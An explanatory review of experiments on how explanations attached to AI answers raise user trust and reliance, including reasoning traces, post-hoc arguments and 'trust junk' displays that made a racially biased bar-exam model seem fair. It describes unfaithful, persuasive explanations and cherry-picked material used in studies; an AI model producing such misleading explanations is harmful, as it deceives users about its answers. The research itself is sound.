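# Why explanations may increase trust in an AI's answers: authority, complexity, confirmation bias and low motivation to question

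## What trust in an AI's answer means and how it is measured

Many AI systems now give reasons along with their answers, and people often accept an answer more readily when it comes with reasons, even if it is wrong. For example, a traveller might ask a chatbot whether a passport with four months left on it is enough for a two-week holiday abroad. The chatbot says no and adds three paragraphs of reasons, explaining that many countries want six months of validity on arrival, that airlines turn passengers away at the desk, and that an urgent renewal takes about a week. The traveller has to decide whether to accept the answer and pay for a new passport. If the country only requires the passport to be valid for the whole stay, the answer is wrong, but all three paragraphs may still be true and none of them reveals the mistake.

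The research field that builds and tests such reasons is called explainable AI. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) accepted that explanations are partly meant to persuade, but held that people are persuaded only as a result of understanding how the system works and what mistakes it can make. The traveller's case suggests that people can also be persuaded without that understanding. To find out how often that happens, and why, researchers first have to define explanation and trust.

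### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is any material presented with an AI's answer as an account of why the system gave that answer or why the answer is right. These can differ, because a good argument for the answer may have played no part in producing it, and an accurate account of how the system reached the answer may give no reason to believe it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation reflects the model's underlying computation and "plausibility" to mean how coherent and understandable it looks to people. Sun warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while misdescribing what the model did.

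The following kinds come up most often in the experiments:

- A feature-based explanation displays which parts of the input counted most towards the answer. In the traveller's question, the words "four months" might appear in dark shading and "holiday" in pale. Two common tools for this are LIME, which alters the input many times, watches how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results, and SHAP, which averages the difference each word makes across many combinations of the other words.
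- A post-hoc explanation is one that a system generates after the answer and does not take from the process that produced it. The three paragraphs on passports are an example, if the chatbot wrote them to support a "no" that it had already given.
- A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer, for instance: "Two weeks away, four months left, so it is still valid on the way home. But is there a six-month rule?"

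The kinds overlap, since LIME and SHAP also produce their explanations after the model has answered. Users may also not know which kind they are reading. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display what seems to be a summary of their models' traces, not the actual traces. A reader can hardly tell a summary of the model's working from an argument that the model composed after answering.

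### Stated trust, reliance and overreliance

Researchers distinguish stated trust, which is how much users say they trust the AI, usually on a rating scale, from reliance, which is whether they adopt its answer. The distinction goes back to the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue from this definition that researchers should measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing behaviour. A common questionnaire has twelve items, and researchers average or add up the replies to give each user one score. To measure reliance, they can count how often users adopt the AI's answer. If the answer is a number, they can also calculate the "weight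 of advice", which is how far a user moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Somebody who guesses that a flat is worth 200,000, reads an AI estimate of 300,000 and settles on 250,000 has a weight of advice of one half.

Studies that ignore this distinction can seem to disagree. Scharowski and colleagues describe two experiments from 2019 that set out to measure trust. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and found that heatmaps and examples raised trust, which they measured as the share of machine predictions that people followed. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues asked people about an algorithm for university admissions and measured trust with a survey scale. The explanations they tested did not change people's scores. These results do not contradict each other, because the experiments measured different things.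 Such differences may explain some of the disagreement in the literature over whether explanations raise trust.

People can say they trust one system more than another without relying on it more. In an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, cited by Scharowski and colleagues, people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. People can also rely heavily on a source they trust less. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) considered human experts better sources of knowledge than AI, but said they turned to AI more because it was available at any hour and nobody would judge them for asking. The interviews recorded only what students said about their habits, not their observed behaviour. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, found that questionnaire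 results didn't match behaviour in several of the studies it covered.

Whether reliance is appropriate depends on whether the AI was right. Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Reliance can rise without a rise in overreliance if users accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. Overreliance can also rise while total reliance stays the same, if users accept more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and observed that two popular measures, how often users agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer, don't account for whether that answer was right.

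Users can also agree with an AI without being influenced by it. A traveller who already believed in a universal six-month rule, for example, would have said "no" without any chatbot. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments used a two-step procedure, in which users commit to their own answer, then see the AI's, and may then revise. Researchers can then count only the informative cases: how often users who started out wrong switched to a correct AI answer, and how often users who started out right kept their answer when the AI's was wrong. However, the procedure is somewhat artificial, because most people who ask a chatbot a question have not written down their own answer beforehand. Records of real conversations avoid this problem, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they document what users say next and reveal little about users' private beliefs and later decisions.

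### Measuring discrimination and acceptance separately

An explanation can change users' decisions in two ways. It can make users better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination), or it can make them more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong (an acceptance shift). Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, provides a measure of each. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who must catch faulty AI outputs, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, followed them in treating advice-taking as a detection task.

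Let H be the share of correct AI answers that users accept and F the share of wrong ones that they accept. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a standard normal score. This score is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, with that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

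The formulas assume that every answer leaves the user with some degree of conviction that it is right. Conviction follows one bell curve for correct answers and another of equal width for wrong answers. The curves overlap, but correct answers produce more conviction on average. The user accepts an answer if their conviction is above a cutoff. Discrimination, d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and it is zero if users accept wrong answers as often as right ones. The acceptance threshold, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks. At c = 0 users lean neither way, while a negative c means they tend to accept answers and a positive c means they tend to reject them.

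An invented example shows how the two numbers can diverge. Three groups of travellers each judge 200 chatbot answers about entry rules, 100 right and 100 wrong. One group sees only the answers, another sees them with three paragraphs of general travel advice, and the third sees them with a passage from the country's regulations.

| What users see | H | F | d' | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
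| Answer alone | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 | 60% |
| Answer with general advice | 85% | 70% | 0.51 | −0.78 | 57.5% |
| Answer with the regulation | 85% | 30% | 1.56 | −0.26 | 77.5% |

The general advice makes users accept more answers, whether correct or incorrect, and hardly changes d'. The regulation improves discrimination without changing c. A researcher who looked only at correct answers would see 85% acceptance in both groups and conclude that the explanations worked equally well. A researcher who counted all accepted answers would make a worse mistake and judge the regulation a failure, although it is the more useful explanation, because the group that saw it accepts 115 of 200 answers, compared with 155 in the group with general advice and 120 in the group with no explanation.

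The share of correct decisions is not a safe substitute either. If the chatbot were right nine times in ten and users kept the same habits, the general advice would raise correct decisions from 68% to 79.5%, even though users learned nothing from it about which answers to doubt. Berger and colleagues likewise derive from their model that when an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, greater willingness to accept its answers improves results by itself. What Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, also depends on how accurate the AI is. For the group with general advice, it is 45% when half the answers are right and about 8% when nine in ten are.

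The formulas fail when a user accepts all or none of the answers of one type, because z has no finite value at 0 or 1. The usual correction replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applied it to people sorting pictures of hazardous and safe scenes. With few trials, the correction strongly affects the scores. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four correct and four wrong answers, so a participant who accepted all four correct ones would count as having accepted 87.5% of them. Individual scores are then very coarse, so researchers have to pool participants. Pooling mixes cautious and credulous people and tends to understate d'.

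A change in c can show that users' acceptance of answers shifted, but not why. An explanation might lower how convinced users must be before they accept an answer, or it might leave that threshold unchanged and make every answer, right or wrong, seem more convincing by the same amount. Both produce the same H and F, and therefore the same c.

### Five accounts of the same rise

Researchers have proposed several reasons why an explanation might make people readier to accept an answer.

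- Authority: an explanation makes the AI look like an expert, and users defer to it.
- Complexity: long or technical material impresses users, or hides the flaw among details where they do not find it.
- Confirmation bias: the explanation supports what users already believe, so they let it through without much scrutiny.
- Low motivation: checking the answer seems to cost more effort than it is worth, and users settle for the fact that reasons are there.
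- Good reasons: the explanation contains real evidence, and users are right to give it weight.

All five predict higher trust ratings, so a rating alone can't show which of them produced it. A traveller who gives the chatbot six out of seven may have deferred to its confident tone, stopped following the explanation in the second paragraph, already believed in the six-month rule, not wanted to look up the regulations that evening, or weighed a decent argument and found it convincing.

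Two recent experiments show that a trust rating alone does not indicate whether users catch a model's errors. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) found higher trust where users also followed more of a model's errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the explanations with the highest trust ratings also helped users most in catching errors.

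Measuring d' and c helps somewhat to distinguish the possible reasons why explanations increase trust. If explanations mostly supply real evidence, discrimination should rise over a long run of answers. If users mostly defer or do not bother to check, the main effect should be an acceptance shift. This test is imperfect, because true statements can support a false conclusion, as they did for the traveller. An acceptance shift also fits authority, complexity and low motivation about equally well. Separating these causes requires experiments that vary what accompanies the answer, including a bare-answer condition with no explanation and a condition with a short if-then rule known as an Anchor.

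## Whether explanations make people accept more AI answers

In most of the early experiments where explanations seemed to help people make better decisions with an AI, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their scores, so the higher scores are not evidence that explanations help people spot errors. In Lai and Tan's task with fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. With the AI's help, people reached about 75%, which was better than they did alone but worse than if they had accepted every prediction.

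Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their experiment had 1,626 users, and later papers often cite it for the claim that explanations make people accept AI answers whether or not the answers are right.

### When people and the AI are equally accurate

Each participant judged beer reviews as positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and on 65% of the 20 LSAT questions. In pilot tests, people without help scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they could not reach by copying the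 AI.

The comparison group saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, such as 62.7%. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that either LIME or one of the researchers had chosen. For LSAT questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument that the researchers had based on the preparation book. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, while others also supported its second choice. An "adaptive" version added support for the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low.

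Every group that had the AI's help was more accurate than both the AI alone and unaided people, but explanations did not raise accuracy significantly in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% when they also saw highlights for the AI's answer (p = .24). The corresponding p-values were .22 for book reviews and .64 for the LSAT. Highlights chosen by a human expert did not do significantly better than those from LIME.

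Explanations for the AI's answer tended to improve people's decisions when the AI was right and worsen them when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. Book reviews were an exception, as these explanations improved accuracy by 5% even on reviews the AI had misjudged. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because people found most of those reviews easy. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could see the AI making obvious mistakes and may have started to discount it. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered LSAT questions.

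This evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. The results for wrong AI answers come from only eight reviews in each set and seven LSAT questions, and the paper reports p-values for overall accuracy but not for right and wrong answers separately. The comparison group saw the AI's answers with a confidence score, which can itself change how often people accept an answer. The experiment therefore measured what explanations add to a confidence score, and their effect when added to an answer alone could be larger or smaller.

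Users seemed to find the AI more helpful when it came with adaptive explanations by a human expert. In the beer task, 70% of participants who saw these explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The figures were 65% and 49% for books and 63% and 45% for the LSAT. Bansal and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, and the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

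### Explanations written by language models

Chatbots write whole paragraphs of explanation, which offer more than highlighted words. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested explanations from language models on general-knowledge questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones. If so, it matters what readers are shown, not just whether they are shown something, because a visible contradiction can make them less likely to accept a wrong answer.

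Palod and colleagues tested which types of explanation mislead people most. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 answer mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, as correct or incorrect and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

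The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other four saw the answer with R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered. The table gives the share of correct and wrong answers that each group accepted, and the discrimination (d') and acceptance threshold (c) calculated from those shares.

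| What users saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

For the reasoning trace, for example, z(0.750) is 0.674 and z(0.540) is 0.100. d' is their difference, 0.57, and c is half their sum with the sign reversed, −0.39.

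Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". The figures fit "persuasive", because both kinds of explanation moved c further below zero, meaning that people became readier to accept answers in general. However, both also raised d'. If the reasoning trace had changed only the threshold, leaving d' at 0.16, people would have accepted about 68% of correct answers and 62% of wrong ones. They actually accepted 75% and 54%, so the trace raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The one-sided argument raised acceptance by 14 points for correct answers and 4 for wrong ones. Taken at face value, these results show that the explanations gave people some help in judging the answers. Explanations have also helped users catch errors in other experiments.

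The paper's results for false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, show the same pattern. False trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with the one-sided argument and 41.9% with the trace. Yet Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided arguments increased it. They attribute the high figure in the answer-only group to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones without more material. That is a reasonable explanation, but it implies that the material helped them do so.

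Arguments for and against an answer raised d' about as much as the reasoning trace did, but left c almost the same as for bare answers. Both groups judged correctly 60.4% of the time, but which explanation is better depends on how often the AI is wrong. If nine in ten answers were correct and people still accepted correct and incorrect answers at the same rates, the group with the trace would be right about 72% of the time and the group with arguments for and against about 66%, because the trace group accepts more answers.

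These differences are all uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and the paper gives no significance tests. The difference in d' between the trace and the bare answer is 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.9 if every judgement is treated as independent. On the same assumption, the interval for the difference in c is about −0.46 to 0.05. The real uncertainty about c is probably larger, because some people accept more answers than others, whether or not the answers are correct. The experiment therefore can't establish whether traces improve discrimination or only persuade people to accept answers.

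Participants also said whether the material had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe it. These figures therefore don't prove that convincing traces mislead people.

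### Explanations that keep people near a wrong score

Numerical ratings, unlike yes-or-no judgements, can show how far people move towards an AI's answer. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues used such ratings in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, an experiment published in 2026 with data from 2022. The 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, saw an algorithm's score for each applicant's suitability and then gave their own score from 0 to 100. The algorithm's scores were accurate for three applicants, but the researchers had biased the other three scores downwards by 40%.

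Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how strongly five features, such as work experience and English skills, had counted for or against the applicant. The researchers designed the charts so that comparing them with the CVs would expose the bad scores. In one chart, English skills counted against an applicant whose CV listed fluent English, and a good final grade counted heavily against the same person.

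Participants who saw a chart stayed closer to the algorithm's inaccurate scores than those who didn't (p = .003), but the charts made no significant difference for accurate scores. This is worse than a general rise in acceptance, because the charts increased agreement only where the algorithm was wrong. Participants did notice many of the bad scores, since their ratings differed from the algorithm's by an average of about 15 points when it was accurate and 27 points when it was not.

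Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that explanations would make errors more noticeable, but they found no support for this. The result about bad scores came from an exploratory analysis, although their study plan had mentioned that explanations might convince people without improving their understanding. The paper also mistakenly reports p < .001 for the interaction between explanations and accuracy, when the test value it gives corresponds to about p = .007. The interaction is still significant, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

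The researchers suggest that simply having an explanation may have convinced people, whatever it contained. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the charts for the bad scores were also biased downwards. A participant who trusted the bars without checking them against the CV had apparent reasons to give a lower rating. Researchers would need another group that saw a chart with no bearing on the score to tell whether the chart's presence or its content convinced people.

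The problem did not show up in people's trust ratings, which were almost the same whether or not they saw the charts. People who saw the charts did say they understood the algorithm better, with an average of 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.58 for people who saw no chart.

### Experiments that found no rise, or a fall

Some experiments have found that explanations did not increase acceptance. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), participants predicted from census records whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw the AI's prediction and, if it differed from their own, chose between the two. The AI was right 75% of the time and participants 63–65%. One group saw only the AI's prediction, another also saw its confidence, and a third saw the prediction with a bar chart of each attribute's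 SHAP value.

People who saw the explanation switched to the AI's prediction about as often as those who saw the prediction alone (p = .66). Confidence scores did increase switching (p = .011), mainly when the AI's confidence was high. The comparison group in Bansal and colleagues' experiment saw confidence scores, so it can't be treated as a group that saw only the AI's answer.

With only nine people in each of these groups, the experiment could detect a large effect, as it did for confidence scores, but could easily have missed a moderate one. The explanations may also have added little, because every participant already saw, beside each attribute, how many people in ten with that attribute earned more than $50,000, and the bar chart covered the same eight attributes. Zhang and colleagues did not conclude that explanations never increase acceptance. They pointed out that people in Lai and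 Tan's experiment had become more willing to accept both correct and incorrect predictions.

In another experiment, explanations sometimes reduced trust. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked participants to act as social media administrators and identify offensive tweets. Participants first labelled 15 tweets themselves, then labelled them again with advice from a system that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The system highlighted the four words that had counted most in its decision for some participants, four random words for others, and no words for the rest. The analysis covered 286 people in nine groups.

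The system's accuracy mattered most, and none of the explanations made up for a bad system. With the most accurate system, both genuine and random highlights lowered trust. With the 76%-accurate system, genuine highlights did not lower trust, but random ones did. Papenmeier and colleagues measured stated trust with a 19-item questionnaire and reliance by counting how often people abandoned a correct label for the system's wrong one, and the two measures did not match.

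The tweets averaged only about 15 words, which may help explain the fall in trust. Participants could read the whole text, form their own view and see at once if the highlighted words were irrelevant. An odd highlight would then lower their trust in a system that otherwise seemed to work well.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested what they called bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have no connection to how the AI reached its answer. They found that stated trust and reliance moved in opposite directions. They cite an earlier finding by Eiband and colleagues that "placebic" explanations, which convey no information, can affect trust about as much as real ones. Spillner's team asked 80 people whether songs from past Eurovision Song Contests had finished first or last. Participants guessed for ten songs, using the lyrics and a 20-second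 clip, and then saw predictions presented as an AI's. The researchers had in fact chosen the predictions themselves, making half of them right and contradicting about half of each person's correct guesses.

Half the participants also saw a short text that ChatGPT had written to justify each prediction. The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most. One text praised a singer's "emotive delivery", although the AI was supposed to have seen only the lyrics, the artist's name and the country. People who read these texts were less likely to follow the AI's suggestions and more critical of its performance, yet they reported more trust in it than people who saw only the predictions.

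Both parts of this result are uncertain. Only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire, 16 who saw no explanations and 15 who did, and people who volunteer for an extra questionnaire may differ from those who don't. The group with explanations had also guessed more accurately before seeing any AI output (70% correct, compared with 63%) and had spent longer on their guesses. Spillner and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to chance. But if these participants were more careful, they might well have followed the AI's random answers less often with or without explanations.

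### Whether users can judge the answer themselves

People had their own opinions about tweets, songs and incomes, but most participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment could not solve the exam problems. An explanation might therefore matter more when users have little else to judge an answer by. Before each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew the answer, might work it out with more time, or could not solve it. The results give this idea some support.

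When participants said they could not solve a problem, they judged 46.7% of bare answers correctly, slightly worse than guessing. With a one-sided argument they judged 51.2% correctly, and with a reasoning trace 58.9%. When they said they knew the answer, they judged 80% correctly without any explanation, 76.9% with a one-sided argument and 63.6% with a trace. Explanations seemed to help people who had no answer of their own, but not to help, or even to harm, people who had one. However, only about a fifth of the judgements in the bare-answer group came from people who said they knew the answer, so a few different responses would change these percentages considerably.

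This idea also doesn't explain all the other results. People could judge most beer reviews without help, yet explanations still tended to mislead them when the AI was wrong. Participants in the hiring experiment could read the full CV, but they still stayed closer to the bad scores when they saw the charts. People may not have checked answers they were able to check, but none of these experiments recorded how closely they compared the explanation with the evidence.

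## The 2026 study in which irrelevant explanations raised trust

The hiring experiment could not separate the effect of the charts' content from the effect of simply showing charts. Correll and colleagues came closer in an experiment published in July 2026. They showed people a racially biased model's predictions, along with varying amounts of accurate but mostly unhelpful material. People who saw the most material followed the model more often and said they trusted it more.

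The researchers call this material "trust junk". Wall, Matzen and colleagues introduced the term in *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, a review of 65 papers on trust and design. They used it for visualisations that raise trust but have no meaningful connection to the model or its data.

### A model that used only race and gender

The model predicts whether a candidate will pass the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Correll and colleagues built it from the records of 20,000 people who took the exam between 1991 and 1997. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everybody else will pass. It does not use grades or class rank, which are much better predictors.

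The model is still right for 93.7% of candidates because nearly everyone passes. Predicting that every candidate passes would be right for 94.8%. Switching the prediction for Black men from "pass" to "fail" makes it right for each one who failed but wrong for each one who passed. Since the switch lowers accuracy, more Black men must have passed than failed.

### What each group saw

The 83 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid online studies, and earned $15 an hour. Each participant read the profiles of eight candidates, with the model's prediction for each, and judged whether the candidate would pass. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

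- The baseline group (28 people) saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model.
- The accuracy group (27 people) also saw statistics on the model's performance, including its 93.7% accuracy and a table counting its right and wrong predictions.
- The full-display group (28 people) saw all of this, along with histograms of the candidate's scores and short profiles of the three most similar candidates in the records. These profiles gave each person's actual exam result.

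All three groups could have found the flaw by comparing the eight profiles with the eight predictions, since the extra material removed none of that information. But the researchers deliberately left out anything that would have exposed the bias directly, such as scores for how much each feature counted. No group saw an if-then rule either, although a single short one could have described the whole model.

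### Agreement, trust and perceived fairness

The table gives the average results. The paper combines the baseline and accuracy groups for agreement and for satisfaction with the explanation. Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Baseline | Accuracy | Full display | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 69.5% (both groups) | 69.5% (both groups) | 82.6% | .0025 |
| Stated trust (questionnaire score) | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 | .012 |
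| Satisfaction with the explanation | 26.4 (both groups) | 26.4 (both groups) | 34.2 | .001 |
| Perceived racial fairness | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 | .035 |

People who saw the full display agreed with about 6.6 of the eight predictions, compared with 5.6 in the other groups. They also reported significantly more trust than the baseline group. The accuracy group's trust fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

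These are large effects by the usual conventions. The reported test statistics imply that trust scores had a standard deviation of about 10.5 points, so the 8.5-point gap between the full display and the baseline is about 0.8 standard deviations. Because the study had so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for that gap is wide, from about 3 to 14 points.

The results on fairness are weaker. Correll and colleagues write that the extra material reduced perceptions of bias or unfairness, but the difference was significant only for the question about race. The p-values were .48 for gender bias, .16 for bias in general and .13 for ethics in general. The averages for all four questions leaned in the same direction, which gives the broader claim some support, but less than it seems, because the same people answered all four. The result for race would also not be significant after a standard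 correction for asking four questions, which requires a p-value below .0125.

As its measure of overreliance, the paper reports that people wrongly followed the model in "89.3% of errors" with the full display and 75.3% in the other groups (p = .008), but it is unclear whose errors these are. If they are the model's, people accepted more wrong predictions when they saw more material. If they are the participants', the figure is the share of their mistakes that came from following the model. That share would rise if people rejected fewer correct predictions, even if they accepted no more wrong ones. The paper doesn't give separate acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions, so we can't tell from its averages whether people's ability to tell the two apart changed or only their willingness to accept predictions.

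### What the people who objected had noticed

In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group raised a possible problem with race or gender, and eight said important information was missing. Both kinds of comment were less common in the other two groups. Fewer complaints about missing information are unsurprising, since those groups saw more material, but nothing in that material answered the concern about race or gender.

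No participant described the model's rule correctly, including those who raised a concern about race or gender. Three people, one in each group, were partly right, for example by naming race together with family income, which the model did not use. Some of the 12 people in the baseline group may have reacted to a prediction that a Black man with good grades would fail. Others may have objected to race being listed on the profile. The researchers counted any comment about possible unfairness by race or gender, so their figure includes both kinds of comment.

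Other objections did not identify the flaw. One participant, a law student, called the model unfair because test scores, grades and class rank are imperfect predictors, and someone near the bottom of the class at a low-ranked school can still pass. "A person is not just their data," the student wrote. This would be a sensible complaint about a model that relied on grades, but this one did not use them. The researchers counted 15 comments expressing unease about whether the model could understand a candidate as a whole person, and 19 that explicitly called it fair, including one that said it had "no racial or gender bias".

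The number of objections therefore probably overstates how many people saw the flaw. It also can't show why the groups with more material raised fewer objections. People may have overlooked the pattern among the charts, or they may have noticed something odd and assumed there was a good reason for it because the model was so thoroughly documented.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) found in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* that people who notice bias may still go along with it. Correll and colleagues adapted their fairness questions from this paper. Participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had biased against women. One version of the model used the applicant's gender, and another used the applicant's university, which can reveal gender if it is a women's college. The explanation showed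 how much each feature had counted, the kind of information that Correll and colleagues withheld.

This explanation helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. In both cases, however, it made people accept more of the biased decisions. When the model used the university, telling people outright that it was biased and which universities were associated with women worked better than the explanation. People then recognised the unfairness more often and gave more favourable predictions to the women the model had disadvantaged.

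When people notice bias in an AI, their stated trust may change more readily than their reliance on it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared explanation displays earlier and found that those that led people to perceive more bias also received lower trust ratings.

### The researchers' reasons for the effect

Correll and colleagues describe four techniques that they used to make the material misleading even though it was accurate:

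- Burying in details: complex but irrelevant information overwhelms readers, who accept that they will not fully understand it.
- Appeals to authority: the name of the university, the size of the dataset, the accuracy score and the label "AI system" make a very simple rule look impressive.
- Cherry picking: the display includes favourable statistics and omits those that would reveal the bias. For the same reason, the researchers showed the actual exam results of similar candidates, since the model's predictions for them could have revealed that it failed every Black man.
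- Encouraging folk algorithms: people form their own, often mistaken, theories of how a system works. A display that lists every feature suggests that the model used them all, and a low grade next to a "fail" invites people to assume that one caused the other.

The study concludes that the irrelevant information "soothed" participants or that the amount of data "numbed" them. Both words come from earlier papers, which offered them as suspicions rather than findings. In *Challenges for Transparency*, Weller (2017) worried that a company might give users an empty explanation to soothe them and keep them using its product. He distinguished the audience for an explanation from its beneficiary, which in this case would be the company.

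In *Towards a Theory of Bullshit Visualization*, Correll (2021) used the term "Novocaine chart", after the dentist's anaesthetic, for a chart that numbs viewers to the scale and complexity of the data. Such a chart can make the presenter look clever, the audience feel stupid or powerless, or both. Viewers may therefore be numbed because they defer to an expert or because the complexity defeats them. Correll said it was then unclear whether people give charts more weight than other ways of presenting data.

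The 2026 experiment tested only whether adding material changed people's responses. It did not test the four techniques separately or measure whether people felt soothed or numbed. Most of the added items also served several purposes. The accuracy score, for instance, was both an appeal to authority and a cherry-picked statistic, while the similar candidates added detail, hid the bias and encouraged false theories.

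Every group saw the university's name and the words "AI system", so these cannot by themselves explain the differences between groups. The effect of the accuracy statistics is harder to judge. People who saw them rated the model's racial fairness as highly as those who saw the full display, but agreement rose only with the full display. This might mean that a good accuracy score is enough to make a model seem fair, but that changing what people do takes more material. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the pattern might also be due to chance.

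Participants' comments give some support to the idea of folk algorithms, since people attributed the predictions to grades or family income. But people in the baseline group also had mistaken theories, and the paper doesn't show that the added charts made such theories more common.

Wall and colleagues suggested two further reasons in their review. People given too much information may ignore most of it and rely on one simple cue, such as the system's stated confidence or its maker's reputation. Seeing several views of the same data may create a false sense of completeness. The drop in comments about missing information fits the second reason, because the larger displays still lacked the information that mattered most.

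### How irrelevant the added material was

The experiment is useful because the extra material contained very little that could justify more confidence in the model. In most of the experiments described so far, the explanations gave at least some information about why an answer might be right, so people who accepted answers more readily may have been responding to evidence. The charts in this study did not show which features the model used or how it treated different groups. If people judged the model fairer after seeing the charts, it was not because they had better evidence of its fairness.

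The case is less clear for trust and agreement. The model really is 93.7% accurate, and someone who doesn't know that 94.8% of candidates pass could reasonably take that accuracy as a reason to follow its predictions. The accuracy score therefore doesn't fit well with Wall and colleagues' definition of trust junk as having no meaningful connection to the model or its data.

The profiles of similar candidates were also real evidence, though about the candidate rather than the model. If three people with similar records passed the exam, there is some reason to expect this candidate to pass too. That supports the model when it predicts a pass, but would count against it when it predicts that a Black man will fail. People who used the profiles sensibly might have agreed with more of the "pass" predictions and fewer of the "fail" predictions. The paper reports only overall agreement, so some of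 the rise may have come from people using this evidence well.

The results for agreement and trust are statistically stronger than those for fairness, but part of the material was relevant to agreement and trust. The material was irrelevant to fairness, and the only significant fairness result is the modest one for race. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a fuller display can raise trust in a bad model, but weaker evidence that wholly irrelevant material can.

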